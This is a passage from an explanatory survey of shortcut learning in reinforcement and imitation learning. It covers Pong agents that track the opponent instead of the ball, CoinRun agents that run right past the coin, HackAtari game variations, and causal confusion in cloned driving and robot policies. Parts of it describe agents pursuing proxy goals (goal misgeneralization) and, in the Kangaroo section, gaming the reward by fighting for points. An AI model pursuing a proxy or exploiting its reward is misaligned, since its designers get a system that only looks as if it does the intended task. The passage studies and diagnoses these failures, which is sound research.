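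To check what the tree suggested, the researchers hid the opponent while letting it play on as before. The SCoBot fell to the level of random play. So did the deep agents, even though importance maps (pictures that mark the parts of the input said to matter for the action) had highlighted the ball and both paddles. The second result is more important because the tree gave no direct information about the deep agents, which learned from pixels. It only suggested a hypothesis about them, which the researchers tested by hiding the opponent.

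The agents had also never seen a picture with a missing paddle, and that alone might confuse them. A second altered game keeps the paddle visible. As Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025) explain in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, this game overwrites the opponent's height with its previous value whenever the ball is moving towards the agent, so the opponent stands still while the ball moves normally. This is close to the intervention do(opponent's height = h), and agents trained on the ordinary game do worse here too.

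### Repairing the policy

Delfosse and colleagues repaired the SCoBot by deleting the opponent from its list of objects and retraining it. The action selector could then no longer use any relation involving the opponent. The retrained agent could play with the opponent hidden, and it averaged 17.5 in the ordinary game.

The old agent averaged 17.2, so following the opponent had not visibly raised its final score. This is weak evidence against the idea that the agent learned the shortcut because it raised its score. But the researchers also removed other inputs, such as colours, from the repaired agent, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of following the opponent.

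Deleting an object also removes information that could be useful. A good Pong player might look at the opponent to decide where to aim, and the repaired agent can't. It still wins, using steep shots that the opponent has trouble reaching. The researchers also tried giving agents extra reward for keeping their paddle level with the ball, and report that these agents did not rely on the opponent either.

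Kohler and colleagues made a much smaller repair. Their method, INTERPRETER, distils a network into a short Python program of if-else statements. One of the six tests in their Pong program used the opponent's height. They replaced that term with the ball's height and changed nothing else, with no retraining. The edited program played the ordinary game as well as before and no longer did worse when the opponent stood still. Because only one term changed, this is good evidence that using the opponent's height in that test caused the failure.

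A policy can depend heavily on a feature that appears in only one test in six, so counting how often a feature appears can mislead. *Prism* (2026) compared frequency with importance in agents that play the board game Go and assign each position to one of a set of learned concepts. The agent tested against the program GnuGo normally won every game. The most common concept covered 33.0 percent of positions, and replacing the agent's moves in those positions with random legal moves lowered its win rate by 9.4 percentage points. Doing the same for a concept that covered only 15.4 percent of positions lowered it by 48.2 points.

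### The same confusion in a model of the game

A program for inferring the rules of Pong can make a mistake similar to the agents'. *Better Decisions through the Right Causal World Model* (Dillies, Blüml and colleagues, 2025) presents COMET, which extracts a game's causal rules from its memory using symbolic regression, a search for a short formula that fits the data.

COMET first matches each visible property to a memory cell. For example, the ball's height might be the value of one cell minus 14. It then searches for a formula that predicts how this cell changes from one step to the next. If the formula involves a new cell, such as one that holds the ball's vertical speed, COMET searches for a formula for that cell too, and continues until the formulas involve no new cells. Finally, a language model labels the cells with their likely meanings.

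The researchers ran COMET on one game of Pong played by a person, about 8,000 steps long. It correctly found the cell for the ball's vertical speed, but it also used this cell as the opponent's speed. The two speeds match in the vast majority of steps. The opponent actually moves down if the ball is below it and up if the ball is above it, but this rule takes a longer formula, and the search favours short ones.

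An intervention would distinguish the two rules. Suppose the ball is below the opponent's paddle and moving down, so the paddle should go down under both rules. If someone then reverses the ball's vertical speed in memory without changing its position, the paddle should turn upwards at once under COMET's rule, but under the real rule it should keep going down until the ball is no longer below it.

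COMET made a similar error in Freeway, a game about crossing a road. Its formula for the cars' movement included a memory cell that stays at −1 until the game ends. The formula gives the right answer, but changing the cell by hand has no effect on the cars' speed.

Dillies and colleagues made such changes themselves to check COMET's results, but had not yet built them into the algorithm. They also propose asking a language model to pick the more sensible rule. That might work for Pong, but the answer could come from the model's prior knowledge of the game instead of from the data. Kohler and colleagues raise this concern about using language models to explain policies.

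Even a perfect version of COMET would describe only the game. It could show a designer that the opponent's paddle is a likely proxy for the ball, but the designer would still have to examine an agent to find out whether it uses that proxy.

### When the tree is only a copy

A SCoBot's tree plays the game itself, so the tests in the tree are its policy. But a tree distilled from a network to explain it may not behave like the network.

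Bastani and colleagues trained a decision tree with 31 nodes to imitate a network that played a simplified Pong, with a wall in place of the opponent. The tree scored perfectly in 50 trial games. They then used software to check whether it could ever lose, and found that it could miss a ball that started near the edge of the screen. The original network did not fail in that case.

A common measure of the match between the two is fidelity. *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation* (2026) defines it as the share of held-out situations in which the tree and the network choose the same action:

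fidelity = (1/n) Σₓ 1[tree(x) = network(x)]

where *n* is the number of situations and the bracket counts 1 for agreement and 0 otherwise. If the situations come from ordinary play, this measure has the same weakness as the training score. A tree that follows the ball and a network that follows the opponent would agree almost all the time, so fidelity could be close to 1 although the two policies rely on different features.

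Bastani and colleagues distilled a 769-node tree for Atari Pong from a network that received the full image, but they gave the tree only the ball's position and velocity and the motion of its own paddle. The tree therefore could not have shown a dependence on the opponent, even if the network had one. Anyone who took the tree as an explanation of the network would have concluded that the network relied on the ball.

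*Mitigating Information Loss in Tree-Based Reinforcement Learning via Direct Optimization* (Marton, Grams and colleagues, 2024) presents SYMPOL, a method that trains a tree directly by reinforcement learning instead of copying another policy. The table compares average rewards in three standard control tasks, where higher is better. The distilled trees come from a simplified version of VIPER, which the researchers found performed similarly to the full version for small trees.

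| Task | Neural network | Distilled tree (up to 8 tests deep) | Tree trained directly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pole on a cart | 500 | 476 | 500 |
| Swinging up a pendulum | −191 | −854 | −323 |
| Landing a spacecraft | 241 | −150 | −57 |

The directly trained trees do better than the distilled ones and average about 50 nodes, but they still do much worse than the network in the spacecraft task. A designer who insists on a readable policy may have to accept worse performance.

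Marton and colleagues also found a second shortcut with SYMPOL. In the grid world DistShift, an agent has to reach a goal while avoiding lava, and the positions of both stay fixed during training. The agent solved the task consistently, but its tree showed that it had learned only to avoid stepping into lava and to keep an empty square on its left, which amounts to following the wall. Nothing in the tree made it look for the goal. When the researchers moved the goal and the lava, the agent got stuck, as did agents with unreadable policies. After training with random positions, the agent's new tree contained tests for the goal, and the agent solved the altered mazes.

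More recent work confirms that a copy can perform worse or better than the network it was made from. *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning* (2026) distilled networks into trees with up to 1,024 end points. Most trees performed about as well as their networks, but those for two simulated walking and running robots earned much less reward. In the spacecraft task, the tree did much better than its network, perhaps because the network had overfitted. Since this tree can land the spacecraft when its network can't, it is clearly not an accurate account of that network.

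Larger trees can copy a network more closely, but they are harder to read. Bastani and colleagues' tree came within about 4 percent of a network's reward on a simulated running robot, but it had 9,757 nodes. The trees in *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation* have about 1,800 to 4,200 tests per agent. The paper summarises them by how often each feature appears, and the distance to the nearest target accounts for 18 percent of the tests. As the Go experiment showed, such counts are a poor guide to which features matter.

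### Features that nobody listed

Readable policies are written in terms of quantities that people choose. Kohler and colleagues point out that if the list for the submarine game Seaquest leaves out the oxygen level, the agent cannot learn to act on it. In Ms. Pac-Man, an object extractor may treat the maze walls as background, although the player has to steer around them. Delfosse and colleagues discovered the Pong shortcut because their list happened to include the opponent.

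A missing feature can make a SCoBot play worse, but it doesn't create a hidden dependence, because the tree can't directly use a quantity it never receives. A network that learns from pixels, by contrast, could rely on a background pattern that would never appear in a tree built from a list of objects.

The names must also be accurate. Most of the SCoBot experiments used a nearly perfect extractor that read objects from the game's memory. To imitate a realistic extractor, Delfosse and colleagues made it miss 5 percent of objects and shifted positions by random amounts, typically a few pixels. Agents still learned comparable policies in every game except Kangaroo. But these agents used neural networks as their selectors, so the experiment does not show that the trees would remain as accurate or as easy to read.

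*Selecting Decision-Relevant Concepts in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) goes further and trains networks to recognise the concepts from images. The networks were at least 95 percent accurate for every concept in Pong, a boxing game and a set of grid worlds. In the pole-balancing task, accuracy was lower for concepts involving velocity, at 85 percent or more. The paper passes the networks' raw scores to the policy instead of rounding them to a yes or no, which preserves information. The scores may also carry information that the concept's name does not cover, in which case a person reading the policy would misjudge what it depends on.

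Some newer agents are only partly readable. TU Darmstadt's overview of its research describes BlendRL (2025), which combines a neural network with logical rules written by a language model. In one game, the language model had no information that the agent could shoot its enemies, so the network takes over when enemies threaten. Reading the rules can reveal a shortcut in the situations they govern, but the network's decisions need another kind of test.

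## Experiments that change one thing in the environment

Experimenters cannot read how a neural network makes decisions, as they can with a decision tree, but they can test what its decisions depend on by editing its environment, as in the grass-sand maze. In a richer environment, they also have to rule out other reasons why the agent might fail.

### Designing the test

Pong makes a convenient example because researchers already know its proxy. The heights below are invented.

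1. Name the intended feature and the suspected proxy. In Pong, these are the heights of the ball and of the opponent's paddle.
2. Set one of them by hand so that they disagree, and leave everything else alone. For instance, hold the opponent's paddle at height 60 while the ball arrives at height 100.
3. Write down in advance what each hypothesis predicts. A policy that follows the ball will move its paddle to about 100, and a policy that follows the opponent will move it to about 60. A policy that the altered picture has merely confused has no reason to favour either height.
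4. Make a control change of similar size that leaves the correlation intact, such as repainting the opponent's paddle. If the agent fails here too, its failure in step 2 says little about the paddle's position.
5. Work out how well a policy that ignores the intended feature would do by luck. Even a policy that ignored the ball would sometimes hit it.

It matters which feature the experimenter sets in step 2. In *ReCCoVER*, Gajcin and Dusparic (2022) explain that setting a feature by hand removes the influence of its causes but leaves its own effects intact. If the experimenter moves the ball in Pong, the opponent's paddle follows it and their positions soon match again. Holding the paddle still prevents this.

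### The coin at the end of the level

The best-known test of this kind uses CoinRun, a simple platform game. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced the game to measure how well agents perform on levels they have not seen. A program can generate any number of levels with different obstacles, but the character always starts at the far left, the coin always lies at the far right, and only the coin earns a reward. An agent that runs right without looking for the coin therefore does well on new levels.

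Langosco and colleagues trained agents on such levels and then put the coin in random places that the agent could reach. The agents could still get past enemies and obstacles, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

An agent that ignores the coin will still run into it sometimes. The researchers measured how often this happens by making the coin invisible to the agent. Their trained agents missed the visible coin less often than agents that couldn't see it, so they may not have ignored it entirely.

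*CoinRun* (2023), a later paper named after the game, shows why a baseline matters. An agent trained with the coin always at the right collected 59.13 percent of randomly placed coins, compared with 55.50 percent for a baseline agent. Without that comparison, the first agent might seem to have partly learned to look for coins. The paper suggests that the trained agent's small lead came from its skill at avoiding monsters, lava and dead ends, since it kept moving right, past the coin.

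As with the pill in the grass-sand maze, moving the coin doesn't show what the agent follows instead. In training, the coin lay next to a tall wall, so the agent might have learned to go to the wall rather than to go right. Further experiments by Langosco and colleagues favoured going right. They also found that the critic, the part of the network that estimates future reward, had learned a different proxy from the part that chooses actions. The critic's proxy was a location in the level.

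### How much variety removes the shortcut

When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in 2 percent of the training levels, the agents pursued the wrong goal much less often, and randomizing more levels reduced the error further. Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment with coins spread evenly over the rightmost 20 percent of each training level, and their agent learned to handle coins placed anywhere.

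If going right and going to the coin earn the same reward in ordinary levels, moving the coin in any share of levels makes going to the coin the better policy. But the incentive can be very small. If 2 percent of levels are altered and an agent that always runs right still picks up half of the moved coins, it loses only 1 percent of the reward it could have earned.

Such a small incentive isn't always enough. In another of Langosco and colleagues' experiments, an agent looks for cheese in a maze, and the cheese is always in the upper right corner during training. When the researchers moved the cheese elsewhere, the agent still went to the corner. They then trained agents with the cheese placed at random within a region around the corner. These agents still used location as a proxy for the cheese unless the region was quite large.

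*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) proposes training for the worst case instead of the average. In the coin example, the agent that always runs right has an average regret of 1 percent, but its regret is 100 percent in any level where it misses a coin it could have reached. The paper proves, in a formal model, that a policy that approximately minimises its largest expected regret cannot misgeneralize in this way, while a policy that approximately maximises average reward can. In grid worlds, existing regret-based training methods were less prone to misgeneralization than training on randomly varied environments, but they did not always find a policy that minimises the largest expected regret.

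Some proxies are useful steps towards the goal. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to collect keys and open chests, but rewarded it only for opening chests. The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, so every key was worth collecting. In mazes with twice as many keys as chests, the agent routinely collected all the keys before opening the remaining chests, although the extra keys were useless and the detour delayed its reward.

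### Searching for the feature to change

In CoinRun, the researchers had to guess which feature to move. Gajcin and Dusparic automate part of the search for agents that observe a short list of named features. Their algorithm, ReCCoVER, works as follows:

1. It finds the critical states, those that the agent values more highly than any state it could reach with its next action. These are usually moments just before a reward.
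2. In each critical state, it sets one feature at a time to a different value. It keeps only the changes that lead to rarely visited states, which it measures by 1/√n, where *n* is the number of earlier visits. The researchers required a value above 0.9, which in practice means that the agent has visited the state at most once.
3. It runs the agent for a few steps from each changed state. It also runs alternative policies, each trained with a different set of features hidden.
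4. It flags the state if an alternative policy does much better than the agent.

Some changes make the task impossible, such as moving a goal out of reach, and an agent's failure after such a change is not evidence of a shortcut. To rule this out, researchers can test a policy trained without the suspected proxy in the changed environment. If that policy succeeds, the task is still solvable.

The researchers tested ReCCoVER on a taxi agent that has to pick up a passenger and drive to a destination. They added a description of the passenger that usually predicted the destination. To plant a shortcut, they scrambled the destination in the agent's observations during training, which forced the agent to rely on the description. ReCCoVER found 16 critical states and flagged 4 of them, all just before drop-off and one for each possible destination. It flagged none of the pick-up states, where the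 destination doesn't yet matter.

In a second environment, a car had learned to copy the vehicle in front instead of responding to the traffic light. ReCCoVER flagged one of two critical states, in which the light was red but the vehicle in front drove on. The car followed it through the red light. A policy that had no information about the other vehicle's actions stopped correctly.

That policy could not have driven the whole route, because a driver also needs to watch the vehicle in front to avoid hitting it. A feature can be right to use in one situation and wrong in another, so Gajcin and Dusparic retrained the car to ignore the other vehicle's action only at a red light. They retrained the taxi in a similar way, and ReCCoVER then flagged no states for either agent.

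These results show that ReCCoVER can find a planted shortcut, but it is less clear how well it would find an unknown one. A person still has to inspect the flagged states and work out where the agent should use different features. The number of possible feature sets also doubles with each added feature. The taxi's five features allow 32 sets, of which the researchers used four. The search covers only critical states, so it can miss a shortcut that matters in other states.

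### Making Atari games easier

An agent can fail in a changed environment simply because the task has become harder. Blüml and colleagues therefore looked for changes that make a task easier, or at least no harder, for people. Their collection, HackAtari, contains more than 224 variations on 33 Atari games, each made by overwriting values in the game's memory. In one variation of the road-crossing game Freeway, all the cars stand still.

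They tested the idea with human players on 15 games, with one variation of each. Each participant practised one game for 10 to 15 minutes, then played the original for 15 minutes and the variation for another 15. The paper gives the number of participants as both 128 and 134. According to its appendix, 160 people finished the study and 128 remained after exclusions. The agents had trained only on the original games and did not learn further during the test.

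To compare games with different scoring systems, the researchers calculate a performance change. With S for a player's score and R for the score of random play,

performance change = [(S_modified − R_modified) − (S_original − R_original)] / |S_original − R_original|

In Pong, an agent trained with PPO scores 18 in the original game and −15 in a version where the opponent stands still while the ball approaches. Random play scores −20.62 in both versions, so the agent's margin over random play falls from 38.62 to 5.62, a performance change of −85 percent.

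The table lists some of the results, with the original score first and the score in the variation second. IMPALA is another deep agent, with a more complex network than the others. The SCoBot is the tree-based agent described earlier.

| Game and change | PPO | IMPALA | SCoBot | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout: paddle and ball turn red | 391 → 4 | 303 → 76 | 21 → 21 | 8 → 10 |
| Freeway: all cars stand still | 31 → 8 | 33 → 35 | 30 → 41 | 18 → 36 |
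| Kangaroo: no monkeys or coconuts | 13,525 → 0 | 6,244 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 460 → 2,431 |
| Pong: opponent stands still as the ball approaches the agent | 18 → −15 | 9 → 6 | 16 → 17 | −15 → −12 |
| Space Invaders: shields move three pixels | 1,406 → 1,158 | 11,514 → 8,252 | 335 → 266 | 238 → 287 |
| Ms. Pac-Man: different maze | 7,225 → 357 | 3,652 → 631 | 3,620 → 90 | 997 → 674 |

People improved on 13 of the 15 games. The exceptions were Ms. Pac-Man and Bank Heist, and neither game's variation clearly makes it easier. The Bank Heist variation makes each robbery worth more but also adds police cars that constantly chase the player.

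IMPALA held up best among the deep agents, but it lost more than half of its performance on 10 games. According to the paper's raw scores, those 10 include both unclear cases, so IMPALA lost more than half of its performance on eight of the 13 games where people improved.

The SCoBots lost less than 30 percent on 9 of the 15 games. Colour changes did not affect them, because their policies work with objects and positions. But some of these agents already scored poorly in the original games. In Breakout, the SCoBot scored 21 points in both versions, while PPO scored 391 in the original. In Kangaroo, the SCoBot scored nothing in either version.

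Giving an agent a list of objects doesn't by itself prevent a shortcut either. Another agent received such a list but used a neural network to choose its actions, and its Pong score fell from 19 to −20 when the opponent stood still. The SCoBot's score did not fall, so the version in this study evidently did not depend on the opponent as the first version had.

The human comparison also has weaknesses. Everyone played the variation last, so some of the improvement may have come from practice. People could also adapt during their 15 minutes with the variation, while the agents could not. In Pong, people's performance change was about +55 percent, but only because they started close to random play. After the change they lost by an average of 12 points, not much better than PPO's losing margin of 15.

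The researchers have since made such experiments easier to run. In *JAXtari*, Delfosse, Emunds and colleagues (2026) rebuilt 45 Atari games in JAX, a programming framework that can run thousands of copies of a game at once on a graphics processor. Training an agent from pixels for 100 million steps takes less than an hour. The new versions also allow changes that HackAtari cannot make by editing the game's memory, such as moving the ladders in Kangaroo.

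They trained PPO agents on 15 of the rebuilt games and tested them on variations. Performance usually dropped, even when the variation simplified the game. But they warn that some variations change the goal, the difficulty or the best policy, so a drop does not always mean the same thing. They recommend reporting changes in appearance, game dynamics and reward separately, and keeping simplifications apart from harder versions.

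### When the input is merely unfamiliar

The main objection to all these experiments is that an agent may fail because the changed input is unlike anything in its training. A network trained on one version of a game may respond badly to another version, whatever features it relied on in the first.

If turning the ball red changes the agent's actions while everything else stays fixed, the agent relies on the ball's colour, by the definition of reliance. That settles part of this dispute, but it doesn't show whether the agent had been following a substitute for the ball all along. The agent might have followed the ball as intended and failed to recognise it in red. Training with balls of many colours could fix that problem, but it would not help an agent that had been following the opponent.

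If performance drops even when the game is made easier, added difficulty is unlikely to be the cause. This does not resolve the doubt, because a change that is trivial for people may still be drastic for the network. Someone who has played Breakout for only half an hour has seen balls of different colours all their life, and the network lacks that experience.

Removing dangers can also remove a source of points. In the original Kangaroo, the player can score by punching monkeys or by rescuing a baby kangaroo, and Blüml and colleagues note that agents prioritize fighting over the rescue. If an agent has learned to collect points from monkeys, it will score nothing once they are gone. The agent is not doing what the game's designers intended, but the game does give points for fighting, so this failure is closer to reward hacking than to a shortcut.

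Adding a control change helps more. When Blüml and colleagues turned all the blocks in Breakout red, PPO scored 413, slightly more than in the original game. When they recoloured only the paddle and the ball, which cover much less of the screen, it scored 4. PPO can therefore handle some colour changes, and its failure has something to do with the paddle and the ball.

Freeway provides a closer comparison, because two of its variations stop every car but leave the cars in different places. PPO scored 39 in the first and 8 in the second, compared with 31 in the original game, while IMPALA scored 11 in the first and 35 in the second. The lack of movement alone can't explain these results. One possible explanation is that an agent sometimes waits for a car to pass, which makes sense in moving traffic but leaves the agent stuck if the car is stationary. Testing this explanation requires more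 than the scores, such as recordings of the agents' actions.

A control is useful only to the extent that it matches the main change, and there is no standard way to match them. Matching them by the number of altered pixels works poorly. In Space Invaders, moving the shields by one pixel reduced DQN's score from 4,173 to 1,314, while PPO's score rose slightly.

The best answer to the objection is to predict the agent's actions. A confused agent could do almost anything, whereas one that relies on a shortcut would make a particular mistake. In the Pong example, suppose a policy that follows the opponent would end up within five pixels of the opponent's height in 90 percent of trials, and a confused policy would do so in 10 percent. If the agent does so in nine of ten independent trials, that result is about 43 million times as likely if the policy follows the opponent as if it is confused.

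Langosco and colleagues build a similar comparison into their formal definition of goal misgeneralization. Let τ be the agent's trajectory, the sequence of situations and actions in one run. They compare two probabilities:

p_agent(τ) = Σ_R p(τ | R) η(R)

p_device(τ) = Σ_d p(τ | d) η(d)

In the first line, R is a possible goal, written as a reward function, and η(R) is how plausible that goal is before anyone observes the agent. In the second, *d* is a policy that does not pursue a goal. An agent misgeneralizes its goal if it earns little reward in the new environment and, on average, p_agent(τ) is higher than p_device(τ). The analyst ranks the candidate goals by p(τ | R) η(R) to work out which one the agent is pursuing. One natural version of this calculation is infeasible in practice, and Langosco and colleagues computed the probabilities explicitly only in a small grid world. The CoinRun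 result fits the definition informally, since an agent that skilfully avoids obstacles on its way to the wrong place is probably pursuing a goal.

Agents can behave consistently even in situations quite unlike their training. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 108 agents to find an object of a particular shape and colour in a maze, then trained some of them on a different object. The researchers tested every agent with 276 pairs of objects, including colours and shapes that no agent had seen in training, and recorded which object the agent reached first in each of 100 runs.

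If the agents had chosen erratically, their choices between some pairs would not have predicted their choices between others. Brown and Young gave each object a score for each agent and modelled the probability of choosing object A over object B as

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score(A) − score(B)))

They fitted the scores to three quarters of the pairs, then used them to predict which object the agent chose more often in each remaining pair. The predictions were correct for 89.73 percent of these pairs, although training had not required consistent preferences.

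Shape usually mattered more than colour in these choices. Langosco and colleagues found that colour mattered more for an agent trained to find a yellow line. When offered a yellow gem and a red line, it chose the gem in 89 percent of 102 trials. The training reward had favoured neither colour nor shape.

These experiments show what a policy does when two features conflict, which may differ from how it uses them when they agree. For example, an agent might normally use the positions of both the ball and the opponent's paddle, but rely on the opponent's paddle alone when something looks unusual. An experimenter can test for this by starting with small changes, moving the opponent's paddle a few pixels and checking whether the agent's paddle shifts with it.

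HackAtari mostly reports scores. These show that many agents depend on details that hardly matter to people, but they usually don't show how each detail affects an agent's choices. Pong is the clearest exception, because researchers had already identified the shortcut there.

### What a passed test clears

An agent that collects coins in random places doesn't need the coin to be at the end of the level, but it may still depend on the coin's colour. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line that appeared in random places, and the agent still preferred a yellow gem to a line of another colour.

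Changing one proxy at a time can miss a shortcut. For example, suppose the floor, the lighting and the wall colour of a maze all indicate the pill's location in training, and the agent learns to go wherever at least two of them point. If an experimenter changes only the floor, the other two still agree and the agent reaches the pill. The same happens if only the lighting or only the wall colour changes, so the agent passes all three tests without using the pill itself as a cue.

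Moving only the pill would expose this agent at once, even if the experimenter had not thought of any of the three proxies. A test that moves the intended feature is therefore more powerful than a series of tests that each change one suspected proxy. Its results still apply only to the situations tested.

Testing every combination of feature values soon becomes impractical. Ten features with two possible values each allow ten single changes from a given starting point, but 1,024 combinations. An agent could also pass a test because its training included the same changes, as when agents train with randomly placed coins.

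Blüml and colleagues warn that if developers tune agents to the variations in this benchmark, a high score will be weak evidence of how those agents handle other changes. They believe that an agent trained only on the original game that then solves enough variations is likely to be pursuing the intended goal. The number of variations needed depends on the proxies available in that game, including any that nobody has thought to vary.

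## Robots and cars trained on demonstrations

The agents in the game experiments learned from reward. Many robots and self-driving systems learn by copying an expert instead, which needs little or no trial and error on the real machine. In behavioural cloning, the simplest form of imitation learning, engineers record what an expert observes and does, and a network learns to predict the action from the observation. Training maximises

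Σᵢ log π(aᵢ | oᵢ)

where oᵢ is a recorded observation and aᵢ is the expert's action.

The recordings contain what the expert did but not why. Using any feature that predicts the expert's action raises this sum, whether or not the expert responded to that feature. The sum also covers only situations that the expert's actions led to. Once the policy takes over, its actions determine what it sees next, and correlations from the recordings may no longer hold.

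### The brake light

*Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the standard example. Two identical networks learn to drive from the same recordings, but one is given images of the road and the dashboard, and the other is given those images with the dashboard masked. A dashboard light comes on as soon as the driver brakes. The first network learns to brake when the light is on, while the second has to use the road and so learns to brake for pedestrians.

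Suppose the camera takes ten frames a second and the light responds to the pedal one frame late. In a minute of driving with one two-second stop, the rule "brake if the light is on" gives the wrong action in only two of 600 frames, at the start and the end of the stop. The rule would be just as accurate on new recordings of the same driver. But when the policy drives, the light comes on only after the policy has braked, so the policy never begins to brake.

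*Why Online Reinforcement Learning is Causal* (2024) expresses the mistake with two probabilities for the human driver:

P(brake | light on) ≈ 1

P(brake | do(light on)) = P(brake)

If someone switched on the light by hand, the driver would be no more likely to brake than usual.

De Haan and colleagues call this failure causal misidentification, though most later work uses "causal confusion", from their title. It explains how more information can make a policy worse. The driver's previous braking turned on the light, and the pedestrian who prompted it is usually still in the road, so the driver is usually still braking when the light is on. A network that can see the light can therefore use it as an extra proxy.

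The researchers tested this in five simulated tasks, including a hopping robot and three Atari games. They added the expert's previous action to the policy's input. In the games, it appeared as a number in the corner of the screen. Policies with this extra input needed many more demonstrations to earn the same reward as policies without it, or never earned it. In Pong, the policy given the number played worse than the one without it, even though it was better at predicting the expert's actions in new recordings.

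They also cite driving results from Wang and colleagues, who compared policies with and without the car's past positions as input in the video game Grand Theft Auto V.

| | With past positions | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction error on new demonstrations (perplexity) | 0.834 | 0.989 |
| Distance | 144.92 | 268.95 |
| Interventions | 2.94 ± 1.79 | 1.30 ± 0.78 |
| Collisions | 6.49 ± 5.72 | 3.38 ± 2.55 |

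The policy with more information again predicted better but drove worse. However, the spreads for interventions and collisions are wide, and the comparison doesn't show which part of the history the policy relied on.

### Testing the candidates by intervention

In MountainCar, a task about driving up a hill, analyzing the recordings would not have been enough to identify the proxy. The proxy, the previous action added to the inputs, shared 0.654 bits of information with the expert's next action, while one of the two real causes shared only 0.377 bits. A standard method of causal discovery checks whether an input still adds information once the previous situation and action are known. On this test, all three inputs dropped below 0.03 bits because the present situation follows almost entirely from the past, so the method would have dismissed the real causes along with the proxy.

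De Haan and colleagues therefore let candidate policies act:

1. They list the *n* variables in the input. Each either influences the expert's action or doesn't, which gives 2ⁿ possible causal graphs. A mask G of ones and zeros represents each graph.
2. They train a single network for all the masks. Every training example comes with a random mask that hides some variables, and the network also receives the mask itself. The policy for a mask is π_G(x) = f(x ⊙ G, G), where ⊙ sets the hidden variables to zero.
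3. They run the policy with one mask for a whole episode and record its total reward.
4. They fit a score that adds up a weight for each visible variable, use it to choose promising masks for further episodes, and finally keep the best one.

With two variables, a pedestrian and a brake light, there are four masks, and the one that shows the pedestrian and hides the light should get the highest reward. With 30 variables there are over a billion masks, too many to try. The additive score makes the search manageable under the assumption that each variable helps or hurts separately.

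A second version of the method uses an expert instead of a reward. It finds the situations where the masked policies disagree most, collects the expert's actions there, and keeps the mask whose policy best matches them.

In MountainCar and the hopping task, the first version found the correct variables and, after tens of episodes, performed almost as well as a policy without the proxy. It also closed the gap with that policy in Pong and one other Atari game, and narrowed it in the third. Asking the expert worked in the two simpler tasks but not in the Atari games.

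The method needs a list of separate variables, which a camera image does not provide. For the games, the researchers used another network to compress each image into 30 or 50 numbers. When they deliberately mixed MountainCar's variables together, the reward fell from −137 to −145 without expert queries and from −140 to −165 with them. The first version also has to let bad candidate policies act, which is harmless in a game but not on a road.

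In Pong, the method kept the ball and the paddles and discarded the number in the corner. This may correctly describe what the expert relied on, but the expert was an agent trained with PPO, and such agents can depend on the opponent's paddle. A learner that perfectly recovers the expert's reasons also learns any shortcuts the expert uses.

### Policies that repeat the previous action

A policy that sees two successive frames can infer the previous action from the difference between them, even if nothing displays that action. Wen, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories*, describe a car waiting at a red light. The expert brakes in every frame until the light turns green, then accelerates. A policy that repeats the expert's previous action is wrong only once on this demonstration, but on the road it would never start moving.

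Wen and colleagues call this the copycat problem. They expect it when the expert's successive actions are strongly correlated and the policy can infer earlier actions from the history. The proxy arises here because the expert's actions change little from one step to the next, whereas in policy confounding the agent's own routine creates it.

They trained policies for six simulated robots and hid the robots' velocities, so a single frame did not contain everything the policy needed. To look for copying, they measured how well a small network could predict each action from the previous nine. For all six robots, the cloned policy was easier to predict than the expert. On the hopping robot, the mean squared error was 0.0086 for the expert and 0.0011 for the clone. Some cloned policies for a running robot never left their resting position. A clone that averages out random variation in the expert's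 actions would also be easier to predict, so predictability alone does not prove copying.

The remedy they tested gives stronger evidence. A second network is trained to predict the previous action from the policy's internal representation, while the policy is trained to make that prediction fail. The second network also receives the expert's current action, because otherwise training would remove all information about the previous action, including what it shares with the current one. A further penalty limits how much information the representation carries.

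The table shows average rewards, where higher is better.

| Robot | One frame | Two frames | Two frames with the remedy | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 1,300 | 1,750 | 2,150 | 2,348 |
| Hopper | 275 | 293 | 1,086 | 1,780 |
| Humanoid | 587 | 565 | 671 | 4,963 |
| Reacher | −79 | −64 | −54 | −10 |
| Walker | 363 | 592 | 1,296 | 2,428 |
| Half-cheetah | −38 | 820 | 1,250 | 1,336 |

These results show that plain cloning wastes much of the information in the second frame. They do not show that more information makes a policy worse, since the second frame helped five of the six robots. Prediction error on demonstrations is a poor way to choose between policies. On the hopping robot, the remedy without its information penalty had about ten times the error of plain two-frame cloning in predicting the expert's actions, but earned more than twice the reward (683 against 293).

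Wen and colleagues also tested de Haan and colleagues' method on four of the robots, where it scored lower than plain two-frame cloning. They attribute this to the method failing to separate the variables in these more complex inputs. Their own remedy did not significantly improve results when the policy worked from images.

### History in current robots

Many robot designers now avoid the problem by leaving history out. According to *BPP* (2026), most high-performing robot policies act only on the current observation, because adding history often hurts performance. Like masking the dashboard, leaving out history removes useful information along with the proxy. For example, a robot without memory can't keep track of which drawers it has already searched.

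As a compromise, *BPP* uses a vision-language model to pick out a few meaningful moments from the past. *Workspace Models* (2026) argues that running a large model to select memories during a task causes significant delays. It still lists causal confusion and copying among the obstacles to policies with memory.

The confusion also occurs without any history. In a simulated maze from *Scalable Causal Imitation Learning* (2026), wind disturbs the compass of a four-legged robot. Policies that use the compass turn into walls when the wind changes direction. Causal methods exclude the compass and navigate by position, joint angles and velocities. *Improving Generalization Ability of Robotic Imitation Learning by Resolving Causal Confusion* (2025) reports that a robot's performance dropped drastically after a mild change in its surroundings.

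*GABRIL* (2025) uses where people look as an extra training signal, which adds some of the information missing from the recordings. This can help when the expert looks at the pedestrian, but it would not rule out a feature that the expert looks at without acting on it.

### Robots that can ignore their instructions

Newer robot policies receive an image and an instruction such as "put the spoon on the towel". Most are vision-language-action models, which are networks trained first on images and text, then on robot demonstrations. The policy should use the image to locate objects and the instruction to determine the task. But if each scene in the demonstrations appears with only one task, the image alone is enough to choose the action.

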